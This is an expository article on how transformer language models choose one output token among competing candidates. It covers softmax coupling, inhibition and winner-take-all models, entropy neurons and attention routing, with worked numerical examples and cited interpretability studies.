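# How Transformer Language Models Choose Among Competing Outputs: Inhibition, Winner-Take-All Dynamics and Attention Routing

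## How a transformer picks one token among many candidates

Language models produce text one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Usually several candidates would make a plausible continuation, but only one is output. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a stack of similar layers. How a transformer gets from several candidates to one is an open question in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what those layers compute. The candidates might suppress each other inside the network, or a small lead might grow from layer to layer until only one candidate remains active. Attention might retrieve one candidate and not the others. Or the candidates might affect each other only in the last step, where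 the model converts scores into probabilities.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer research model at the AI company Anthropic the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model assigned "basketball" a probability of 65%. Football, baseball and every other token in the vocabulary shared the remaining 35%.

### From the prompt to a list of scores

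A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, here roughly one per word. Tokenizers differ, and they split less common words into several tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum". So "candidate" sometimes means a token and sometimes the concept behind it. When the word for a concept spans several tokens, the model can output only the first of them in one step.

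The model looks up a vector for each token, and from then on it keeps one running vector per token position. This is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, with $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

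The final vector is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers wrote. Because layers can only add to the stream, they can remove a candidate only by adding its negative. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) saw hints that some components do this, reading information from the stream and writing its negative back.

The prediction comes from the last position, the one for "of". At the start, the vector there encodes little more than the word "of" itself, so attention has to bring in the information about Jordan.

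An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs independently. Each head has two separable parts. The QK circuit (for query and key) sets where the head attends: it compares the vector at "of" with the vector at each position up to and including its own, which yields one score per position, and then applies softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The OV circuit (for output and value) sets what the head copies from the positions it attends to. For a head at position $i$:

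$$\mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $d$ is the dimension of the head's queries and keys, and the condition $j \le i$ restricts the head to the current and earlier positions. Suppose a head at "of" puts a weight of 0.9 on "Jordan". It multiplies what its OV circuit extracts from the "Jordan" vector by 0.9 and adds the result to the stream at "of". Earlier layers have already added information about the person to the "Jordan" vector. Often the OV circuit amounts to copying. A note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes such a head as converting a representation of X into a representation of "say X". Copying seems common, at least in very small models. Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in a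 one-layer model copied to a significant degree.

After attention comes the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much larger set of neurons, passes each through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and projects the result back down:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Attention mostly moves information between positions, whereas MLPs mostly transform it and retrieve facts. Each active MLP neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. That direction can point towards some tokens and away from others, so a single neuron can raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the logit for "football".

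Normalisation layers rescale the vector before each of these steps and again before the final readout. LayerNorm, the common version, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that Llama 2 and other models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Interpretability researchers usually treat the divisor as a constant for a given prompt, which keeps the rest of the arithmetic linear. But the divisor depends on the whole vector, so adding a large component that favours one candidate can shrink the components for all the others that the next layer reads.

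### From scores to one token

At the end, the model multiplies the vector at "of" by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum if the last normalisation's divisor is treated as fixed. A single head or neuron contributes the dot product of its output with the token's column. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. The difference between two logits is more useful for comparing rival candidates, because a head that adds 2 to both the basketball and football logits doesn't change which is higher.

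Softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Imagine that the vocabulary held only three sports, with these invented logits:

| Candidate | Logit $z$ | $e^{z}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 4 | 54.6 | 66.5% |
| football | 3 | 20.1 | 24.5% |
| baseball | 2 | 7.4 | 9.0% |

If basketball's logit rises to 5 and the other two stay the same, the probabilities become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Football loses more than half of its share even though its logit hasn't changed. If basketball's logit instead stays at 4 and both rivals drop by one, to 2 and 1, the probabilities are the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Promoting the winner and suppressing all its rivals by the same amount therefore give identical outputs, and telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

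Everything so far is deterministic, so the same prompt yields the same probabilities. A decoding step outside the network then chooses a single token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that the decoding procedure often restricts the set of candidates before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. With the logits in the table, plain sampling would produce something other than "basketball" about one time in three. The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. Because the choice happens outside the network, the network can finish its computation without narrowing the candidates to a single winner.

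### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

Individual neurons are poor units for following a candidate through the layers because most respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for a recognisable concept and are active on few inputs. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that raising or lowering the feature should change behaviour connected with the concept. They also warn that a feature may be only one of several representations of the same concept. Silencing one "basketball" feature may therefore leave other representations of basketball intact.

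One way to get features is to train a transcoder, a replacement for the model's MLP layers that approximates their outputs using sparsely active features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training penalises reconstruction errors, and it penalises feature activity so that few features are active at once. Their transcoders for the 18-layer model had between 300,000 and 10 million features, of which roughly a hundred were active at any token position. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs, the most probable token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, using only those on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

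An attribution graph uses these features to describe the computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the logits of likely outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder missed. Each edge is a signed number giving the linear effect of one node on another, with attention patterns and normalisation divisors frozen. Negative edges are inhibitory, and in the graph for the Jordan prompt some of them run from basketball features to the football logit. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

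### Reading and changing the network

A graph of this kind is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers can test by intervening in that model and observing what happens.

Ablation removes the contribution of a component or feature and measures the change in the output. Researchers may set the activation to zero, replace it with its average over many other inputs, or substitute its value from a different prompt. Zeroing is simple but can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. If ablating a component has no effect, the component may still have contributed to the output, because later components sometimes compensate for its loss, an effect known as self-repair. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tallied positive and negative contributions and found that a median of 53 components supported a given prediction, while ablation showed that only 13 were indispensable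 to it.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the corresponding vector from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that vector was sufficient to carry the difference in this context. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere.

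Steering turns a feature up or down by hand during a forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output. Lindsey and colleagues took a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Such changes are often large. Ameisen and colleagues commonly set a feature to the negative of its normal value, which disturbs the model more than switching the feature off. Steering shows that a feature can influence the output, but it is weaker evidence of how much the feature does so in ordinary operation.

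The logit lens applies the unembedding to the vector at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, without changing the model's computation. This gives a provisional ranking of candidates at every layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using the 48-layer version of GPT-2. The early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses of roughly the right kind of word, and later layers refined them, often getting close to the final answer well before the last layer. There were exceptions, such as a text that repeated a sentence opening about "plasma", where the correct token surfaced only in the last few layers.

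These rankings show when a candidate rises or falls, but not why. A candidate that drops from first place to third may have been suppressed, or the others may have gained more. The ranking can also understate a vector's effect. In one of Lincroft and colleagues' demonstrations, the layer-20 vector at "Tower" decoded to "France" first and "Paris" only third, yet patching it into a Colosseum prompt changed the answer from Rome to Paris. In early layers, the lens often returns nothing sensible, since the model may encode information differently there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's models, corrects for this with a "Jacobian lens", which approximates the remaining layers by their average linear effect over many texts.

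### Five ways for one candidate to gain at another's expense

Circuits also compete during training. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the random starting weights can determine which of several possible circuits a small transformer learns. This differs from the competition among candidates during one forward pass, when the weights are fixed.

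Within a forward pass, "competition" can mean at least five things. Call basketball A and football B.

*Shared normalisation* couples candidates only through a common divisor, so when A's score rises, B's share falls even if B's own score does not change. In the worked example, raising basketball's logit from 4 to 5 lowers football's probability from 24.5% to 11.4%, although football's logit stays at 3. Every transformer with a softmax output has this coupling, whatever else it computes, so it is the explanation to rule out before proposing any other.

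In *one-way inhibition*, A's activity lowers B's activity but not vice versa. For example, an active basketball feature might lower the football logit by one, while no football feature affects basketball.

*Mutual inhibition* means that A lowers B and B lowers A. In a transformer, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so a feature in layer 10 cannot affect one in layer 8. Each candidate therefore needs an earlier representation that inhibits its rival and a later one that its rival can inhibit. For example, a basketball feature in layer 8 weakens a football feature in layer 10, and a football feature in layer 8 weakens a basketball feature in layer 10.

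*Winner-take-all* describes dynamics in which a small lead grows until one candidate is active and its rivals are silent. For example, basketball might lead football by 1.0 to 0.9 in layer 6, 1.2 to 0.6 in layer 9, and 1.5 to 0 in layer 12. Strong mutual inhibition can produce this pattern, but weaker inhibition may leave both candidates active at reduced strength, so evidence of mutual inhibition is not enough to show winner-take-all dynamics. The Jacobian-lens study found some competition among concepts for a limited set of internal representations, but left it unclear whether this resembles the sharp, all-or-nothing selection that some neuroscientists describe in the brain.

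*Routing* is selection by attention, which determines the position that information comes from. If a prompt mentions that Jordan plays basketball and Messi plays football and then asks about Jordan, a head at the last position may attend to "basketball" and hardly at all to "football". Football is then not selected, although nothing has suppressed it. Its representation remains intact at its own position, where a head with a different query could still retrieve it. A softmax normalises the attention weights, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others, but this divides the head's attention rather than the probability of the next token.

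## Winner-take-all competition in theory and in a feedforward network

Psychologists and neuroscientists built the classical models of competition to explain how a brain settles on one of several options. In a typical experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some drifting together and the rest moving at random, and then looks in the direction of the shared drift. *Extending a biologically inspired model of choice* (Bogacz, Usher and colleagues, 2012) describes recordings in which certain groups of neurons gradually raise their firing rates during this task, and do so faster when the task is easier. The animal seems to respond once one group reaches a threshold. The models represent each group as a unit that accumulates support for one option, but they differ in whether the units act on each other.

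### Lateral inhibition

In lateral inhibition, units at the same level lower each other's activity. The best-known version is the leaky competing accumulator, which Usher and McClelland (2001) introduced in *The time course of perceptual choice*. Unit $i$ has activity $y_i$ and receives input $I_i$ in favour of its option. It loses activity at rate $k$ through its own decay, and at rate $w$ for every unit of activity in its rivals:

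$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = I_i - k\,y_i - w\sum_{j \neq i} y_j + \text{noise}$$

With two units, Bogacz and colleagues simplify the analysis by following the difference and the sum of the activities. Without the noise, these obey separate equations:

$$\frac{d(y_1-y_2)}{dt} = (w-k)(y_1-y_2) + (I_1-I_2), \qquad \frac{d(y_1+y_2)}{dt} = -(w+k)(y_1+y_2) + (I_1+I_2)$$

The sum always settles at a fixed level. The difference also settles if decay is stronger than inhibition, but it grows exponentially if inhibition is stronger.

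Firing rates cannot fall below zero, and adding that floor gives a condition for silence. Suppose unit 1 has the larger input and unit 2 is silent. Nothing inhibits unit 1, so it settles where its input balances its decay, at $I_1/k$. It then inhibits unit 2 with strength $wI_1/k$, and unit 2 stays silent if this at least cancels its input $I_2$:

$$\frac{w}{k} \ge \frac{I_2}{I_1}$$

With more units, the winner silences all of them if the inequality holds for its strongest rival. When $w/k$ also exceeds $I_1/I_2$, the argument works with the roles reversed, and the unit with the weaker input can win if it gets ahead first. Bogacz and colleagues simulated three settings with inputs of 4.41 and 3. For these inputs the two critical ratios are 0.68 and 1.47, so with a floor at zero each setting gives a different outcome:

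| Decay $k$ | Inhibition $w$ | $w/k$ | Outcome with a floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7 | 0.54 | Both units stay active, at 0.30 and 0.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | Unit 1 settles at 0.44 and unit 2 is silent |
| 7 | 13 | 1.86 | Either unit can silence the other, depending on which gets ahead |

So mutual inhibition produces winner-take-all dynamics only when it is strong enough relative to decay and to the gap between the inputs. When inhibition is strong, early input tends to decide the outcome because later input can hardly reverse an established lead. Early input fades when decay is strong, so late input matters more. Usher and McClelland varied when human participants received evidence and found that some gave more weight to early evidence, some gave more to late evidence, and some weighted both equally.

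How hard is winner-take-all to compute? Maass (2000), in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, studied an operation that takes $n$ numbers and outputs 1 for the largest and 0 for the rest. He asked how many threshold gates it takes, a threshold gate being a unit that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some value and 0 otherwise. For three or more inputs, any feedforward circuit, meaning one without loops, needs at least

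$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + n$$

gates. The first term counts pairs of inputs. When two inputs are almost tied for first place, a tiny change in either must flip some gate, and Maass proved that this gate can read those two inputs and no others. The second term counts the outputs, each of which needs a gate of its own.

Three candidates therefore need six gates. The 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would need about 1.26 billion, ten times the number of parameters in the smallest GPT-2. The bound does not carry over directly to transformers, because their neurons output graded values instead of zeros and ones. A unit that computes $\max(0, x)$ can find the larger of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, as $a + \max(0, b-a)$. A knockout tournament built from such units finds the largest of $n$ numbers with only $n-1$ units. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the tournament takes 16 rounds, more than the 12 layers in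 the smallest GPT-2, but for a handful of candidates either circuit is small.

Maass also proved that a single "soft" winner-take-all gate, whose graded outputs reflect the rank of each input, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain when it acts on suitable weighted sums. A network could therefore use competition for computations other than picking an output.

### Races

Setting $k$ and $w$ to zero turns the competing accumulator into a race. Each unit accumulates support independently, and the winner is the first to reach a threshold or the largest when time runs out. *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) simplifies the race further by removing the moment-to-moment noise. One account of neural winner-take-all that Maass describes combines a race with inhibition, so that the first unit to fire inhibits its competitors before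 they can fire.

A transformer produces its answer after a fixed number of layers, so its nearest laboratory counterpart is an experiment in which participants respond when given a signal. Bogacz and colleagues report that, in that design, the linear competing accumulator performs best when inhibition equals decay, and then performs exactly as well as a race model. The analogy is loose, since layers do not sample noisy evidence the way neurons do. Still, it gives no reason to expect inhibition in a network just because the network chooses well.

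A race can also look like suppression. If every layer adds 1 to candidate A's logit and 0.75 to candidate B's, the logits after four layers are 4 and 3, and a softmax over the two gives 73% and 27%. After eight layers the logits are 8 and 6, and the probabilities are 88% and 12%. B's probability has more than halved even though its logit has doubled. A logit-lens plot of probabilities alone would show B's probability falling, although no component had subtracted anything from its logit.

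### Softmax as a compromise

Softmax strikes a balance between giving everything to the top candidate and treating all candidates alike. Suppose we choose probabilities $p$ to maximise the expected score plus the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

$$F(p) = \sum_i p_i z_i - \sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

The first term alone would put all the probability on the largest logit. The second alone would make every candidate equally likely. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, the derivative with respect to $p_i$ is zero when

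$$z_i - \ln p_i - 1 - \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{1+\lambda}}$$

Since the probabilities must sum to one, the denominator must equal $\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which gives softmax. $F$ is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. For the three sports with logits 4, 3 and 2, putting all the probability on basketball gives $F = 4.00$, equal probabilities give 4.10, and softmax gives 4.41.

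Multiplying the entropy term by a temperature $T$ changes the solution to $p_i \propto e^{z_i/T}$. As $T$ approaches zero, the solution approaches a hard winner-take-all outcome. At any positive temperature, every candidate keeps some probability.

Other functions do reach zero. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with the threshold chosen so that the results sum to one. For logits of 4, 3 and 2, it gives basketball a probability of one. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling*, replaced the softmax inside attention with a hard winner-take-all. Except at a tie, small changes in the scores don't change the output of a hard winner-take-all, so its gradient is zero and can't guide training. Zhou and colleagues trained their models using the gradient of softmax instead.

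That gradient follows from $\ln p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Differentiating with respect to $z_j$ and multiplying by $p_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. For two different candidates the derivative is $-p_i p_j$, which is negative and the same in both directions. On paper this resembles mutual inhibition. In the example, a small rise in basketball's logit lowers football's probability at a rate of 0.163 and baseball's at a rate of 0.060. But the other logits stay where they were, and no effect returns to basketball's logit.

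Shared normalisation reduces the probabilities of football and baseball by the same fraction. Since $p_i/p_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$, the ratio between them does not depend on basketball's logit. If football loses a larger fraction than baseball, some component must have changed the gap between their logits.

### Promotion, suppression and the missing zero point

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of softmax by $e^c$, so the probabilities stay the same. Logits therefore have no natural zero. Adding one fixed vector to every column of the unembedding matrix would shift all of a prompt's logits by the same amount and leave the outputs unchanged, but a component that contributed −0.5 to football's logit might then contribute +0.5. The sign of a contribution to a single logit is meaningful only relative to a reference.

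As noted earlier, promoting the winner and suppressing all its rivals equally give the same output. With only two candidates, nothing in the output separates the two explanations, but a third candidate can serve as the reference if its own logit stays fixed. Starting from 4, 3 and 2:

| Change | Basketball | Football | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball's logit rises by 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
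| Football's logit falls by 1 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

Basketball leads football by the same odds in both rows, but it has gained on baseball only in the first.

The reference can be the average logit over the whole vocabulary, a set of unrelated tokens, or the logits that the model produces with the component ablated. The choice can matter because some components shift thousands of logits at once. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. One of these neurons, in the model Pythia 410M, suppresses common words and promotes rare ones when it becomes more active. If the reference were the average logit, this neuron would seem to inhibit any candidate that is a common word.

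### Coupling through a common divisor

Normalisation layers make each candidate's value depend on the others before the output. For example, a two-entry vector with 3 for A and 4 for B has length 5, so after dividing by the length, the next layer receives 0.8 for B. If A's entry grows to 7.5, the length becomes 8.5 and the next layer receives 0.47 for B, although B's entry before the division is still 4.

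Division by a common factor preserves the ratio of A to B, so it cannot silence B by itself, but it can when combined with a threshold. A neuron that fires only when B is above 0.5 would be active in the first case and silent in the second. The residual stream of a real model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and one candidate usually makes up a much smaller part of it than it does here.

A larger divisor before the final readout shrinks all the logits by the same factor, which has the same effect as a higher temperature. Doubling the divisor turns logits of 4, 3 and 2 into 2, 1.5 and 1. Basketball's probability falls from 66.5% to 50.6%, and the order of the candidates stays the same.

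Stolfo and colleagues showed that some neurons work almost entirely this way. Earlier researchers had noticed these entropy neurons in GPT-2. They sit in the last MLP layer and have large output weights, but barely affect the logits directly. They write into a small set of directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. This lengthens the vector without favouring any token.

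To confirm this, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error), once with the final divisor free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor made the effect much smaller and in some cases removed most of it. Direct logit attribution also treats the divisor as fixed, so it doesn't detect these neurons.

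The effect can be large when one candidate is far ahead of the others. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which makes the model very confident about each next token. During the repeat, they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its first-half average, and the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. The neuron therefore normally lowers the model's confidence, which slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. The attention heads that detect the repetition also drive this neuron, so a strong candidate leads to the damping of all candidates, including itself. When the researchers disabled three of these heads, the neuron's activation fell almost to its first-half level.

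Later work confirmed the role of the divisor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the divisors in GPT-2 models with constants, one normalisation layer at a time, and trained the models briefly after each change. In the resulting GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss. Its average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 and it became overconfident, a larger change than disabling these neurons seemed to explain. Yet replacing the divisors raised the loss only slightly, by about 0.03 for the largest model, GPT-2 XL, so GPT-2 can evidently choose among candidates nearly as well without any coupling through them.

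In ordinary models the coupling is still too large to ignore. Baroni and colleagues measured the true direct effect of removing each attention head in GPT-2 Small, letting the divisor adjust. The effects estimated by direct logit attribution were off by an average of 49% of the true effect.

A pure change of scale cannot alter which token ranks first, but Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that entropy neurons occasionally do. They gave models a false statement followed by the same sentence to complete, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Then they set 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 to their average activation. Among prompts where the model had answered from its own knowledge, 0.4% switched to the false answer, compared with 0.2% when they did the same to random neurons. Among prompts where it had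 given a third answer, 2.5% switched to the false one, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Entropy neurons therefore seem to slightly reduce copying from the context, in addition to affecting overall confidence. The difference from random neurons was less clear in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

### Mutual inhibition without a loop

In the competing accumulator, unit A inhibits unit B, which then inhibits A less, so A inhibits B more strongly. This requires a loop, and a transformer layer has none. All the neurons in an MLP layer read the same input vector and none receives another's output. The attention heads in a layer also run in parallel. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, had to add lateral inhibition to such a network, and it did little to help the network generalise. The only loop in text generation is through the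 output, when the chosen token becomes part of the next input.

A network can nevertheless imitate a loop by spreading it over depth. Maass notes that a feedforward circuit with $s \cdot t$ gates can reproduce any circuit of $s$ gates that runs for $t$ steps: each step gets its own copy of the gates. In a transformer, each layer can play the part of one step. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of two candidates in the residual stream, and let each layer apply crossed negative connections:

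$$a' = \max(0,\; a - 0.3b), \qquad b' = \max(0,\; b - 0.3a)$$

Four neurons per layer are enough for this if each computes $\max(0, x)$. For candidate A, one neuron computes $\max(0, a - 0.3b)$ and adds the result to A's direction. Another computes $\max(0, a)$ and subtracts it from the same direction, which cancels the old value and leaves the new one. Two more neurons do the same for B.

The table starts from 1.0 and 0.8. For comparison, its last two columns show one-way inhibition, in which A lowers B by the same rule but B has no effect on A.

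| Layers applied | A, mutual | B, mutual | A, one-way | B, one-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Under mutual inhibition, B reaches zero at the fourth step. Adding and subtracting the two update rules shows why. While both candidates are active,

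$$a' - b' = 1.3\,(a - b), \qquad a' + b' = 0.7\,(a + b)$$

With each layer, the difference between A and B grows by a factor of 1.3 and their sum shrinks by a factor of 0.7. B reaches zero when the difference is at least as large as the sum, or $0.2 \cdot 1.3^n \ge 1.8 \cdot 0.7^n$. This gives $n \ge 3.55$, so it takes four layers. One-way inhibition brings B to zero even sooner, so B reaching zero is not evidence that the inhibition was mutual. A drop in the winner's activation is better evidence, and here A loses half its strength.

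The number of layers limits how close a contest this process can settle. If the candidates start at 1.0 and 0.98, B is not eliminated until the eighth layer. If they start at 1.0 and 0.8 but the inhibition is 0.1 instead of 0.3, B is not eliminated until the eleventh. If they start exactly equal, they stay equal and both weaken. Adding 0.2 to each candidate at every layer also delays the outcome, so the original contest takes eight layers instead of four. Models with only a dozen or so layers would have little room for this process, especially if the candidates do not appear until halfway through.

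The residual stream has no built-in decay, because it carries each value forward unless some layer changes it. This favours winner-take-all, since even weak crossed inhibition widens the gap if enough layers repeat it. But each transformer layer has its own weights, whereas a recurrent circuit uses the same connections at every step, so training would have to build the crossed connections again at every depth, and at matching strength. Normalisation would also make the strength of the inhibition vary with the length of the whole vector, because the neurons would receive $a$ and $b$ after division.

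### What next-token training rewards

Training would build such connections only if they lowered the loss. For each token of the training text, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some context the next token is $i$ with frequency $q_i$. The average loss and its derivative, which follows from the softmax derivative above, are

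$$L = -\sum_i q_i \ln p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - q_j$$

Training therefore raises a token's logit if the model gives the token too little probability and lowers it if the model gives too much, until the probabilities match the frequencies. If two continuations occur 60% and 40% of the time, a model that gives them those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives 99% to the more common one and 1% to the other has an average loss of 1.85. Giving one candidate all the probability is right only where the context leaves no real alternative.

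This objective rewards calibration, which means that tokens given a probability of 60% are correct about 60% of the time. Some models reduce an excessive lead in their last layers. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, applied the logit lens to the model Phi-2 on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy levelled off at about layer 26. Confidence then rose too high, and the mismatch between confidence and accuracy peaked near layer 28 before shrinking towards the final layer, while accuracy hardly changed. Llama and Mistral models showed a similar pattern. Under winner-take-all dynamics, the lead should keep growing until the rivals are gone, but these last layers reduced it. The pattern was clearest on questions that test knowledge. On reasoning questions, accuracy kept rising gradually, so it was hard to tell whether the later layers were correcting confidence or improving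 the answers.

A model that is well calibrated on single tokens may still behave badly over long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the entropy of text that models generate with their loss on human text. Earlier research had found that entropy per token rises as a generated text gets longer, meaning that the model spreads its probability over more candidates. Developers usually handle this instability with methods like top-k and top-p sampling, which remove less likely candidates outside the network, after it has computed their probabilities.

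Developers also train models further to follow instructions, which changes both the training objective and the models' confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined entropy neurons as a possible cause of the change in confidence. It found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, before and after this training, so the change probably has another cause.

The loss depends only on the final probabilities, so intermediate layers could still use winner-take-all. Suppose the context has not yet shown whether "bank" means a riverbank or a financial institution. If an early layer suppresses the river reading, later layers cannot give words such as "muddy" enough probability. If both readings stay active, later layers may combine them and promote words that fit neither. Which error raises the loss more depends on how strongly the context favours one reading and how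 well the later layers distinguish the two.

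## Attention as a selector among candidates in the prompt

Some prompts already contain the candidate outputs. In "Jordan plays basketball. Messi plays football. Jordan plays", each sport has its own position in the text, and the model can answer by attending to the right one and copying it. The selection then happens in the attention heads, before the model computes its final logits.

### How positions compete for a head's attention

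A head's attention weights sum to one. Suppose that a head at the last token gives "basketball" and "football" a score of 3 each and ignores everything else. Both get a weight of 0.5. If football's score drops by 2, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12:

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

Basketball's weight grew because the divisor shrank. Its score is still 3 and the vector at "basketball" is the same as before, so no signal has passed between the two candidates.

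This is shared normalisation, but unlike the output softmax, it can change the logits. The output softmax acts after the model has computed the logits, whereas a head applies softmax first and then multiplies what it copies by the resulting weights. For example, a head that adds 5 times its attention weight to the logit of each token it attends to would add 2.5 to each sport's logit when the weights are equal. After the drop in football's score, it would add 4.4 to basketball's logit and 0.6 to football's. A rival's attention score can therefore change a candidate's logit without any component subtracting from that logit.

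The weights of two candidates rarely sum to one, because other positions also get some weight. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) classed between 43% and 78% of the heads in five models as sinks. A sink allows both candidates to get little weight. If the candidates score 2 each and the first token scores 0, each candidate gets 47% of the weight and the first token gets 6%. If both candidates' scores fall by 4, each gets 11% and the first token gets 79%.

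### Sharp and diffuse attention

How sharply a head selects depends on the gaps between the scores and on the number of positions. If one position leads $n-1$ tied others by a margin $\Delta$, its weight is

$$a = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

which exceeds one half only when $\Delta > \ln(n-1)$.

| Lead $\Delta$ | 2 positions | 10 positions | 100 positions | 4,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
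| 2 | 88% | 45% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 60% | 4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 85% |

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives the general rule that attention can single out one of $n$ candidates only when the winning margin divided by the temperature exceeds roughly $\log n$. A head that selects one candidate cleanly in a short prompt may therefore spread its attention over several in a long one.

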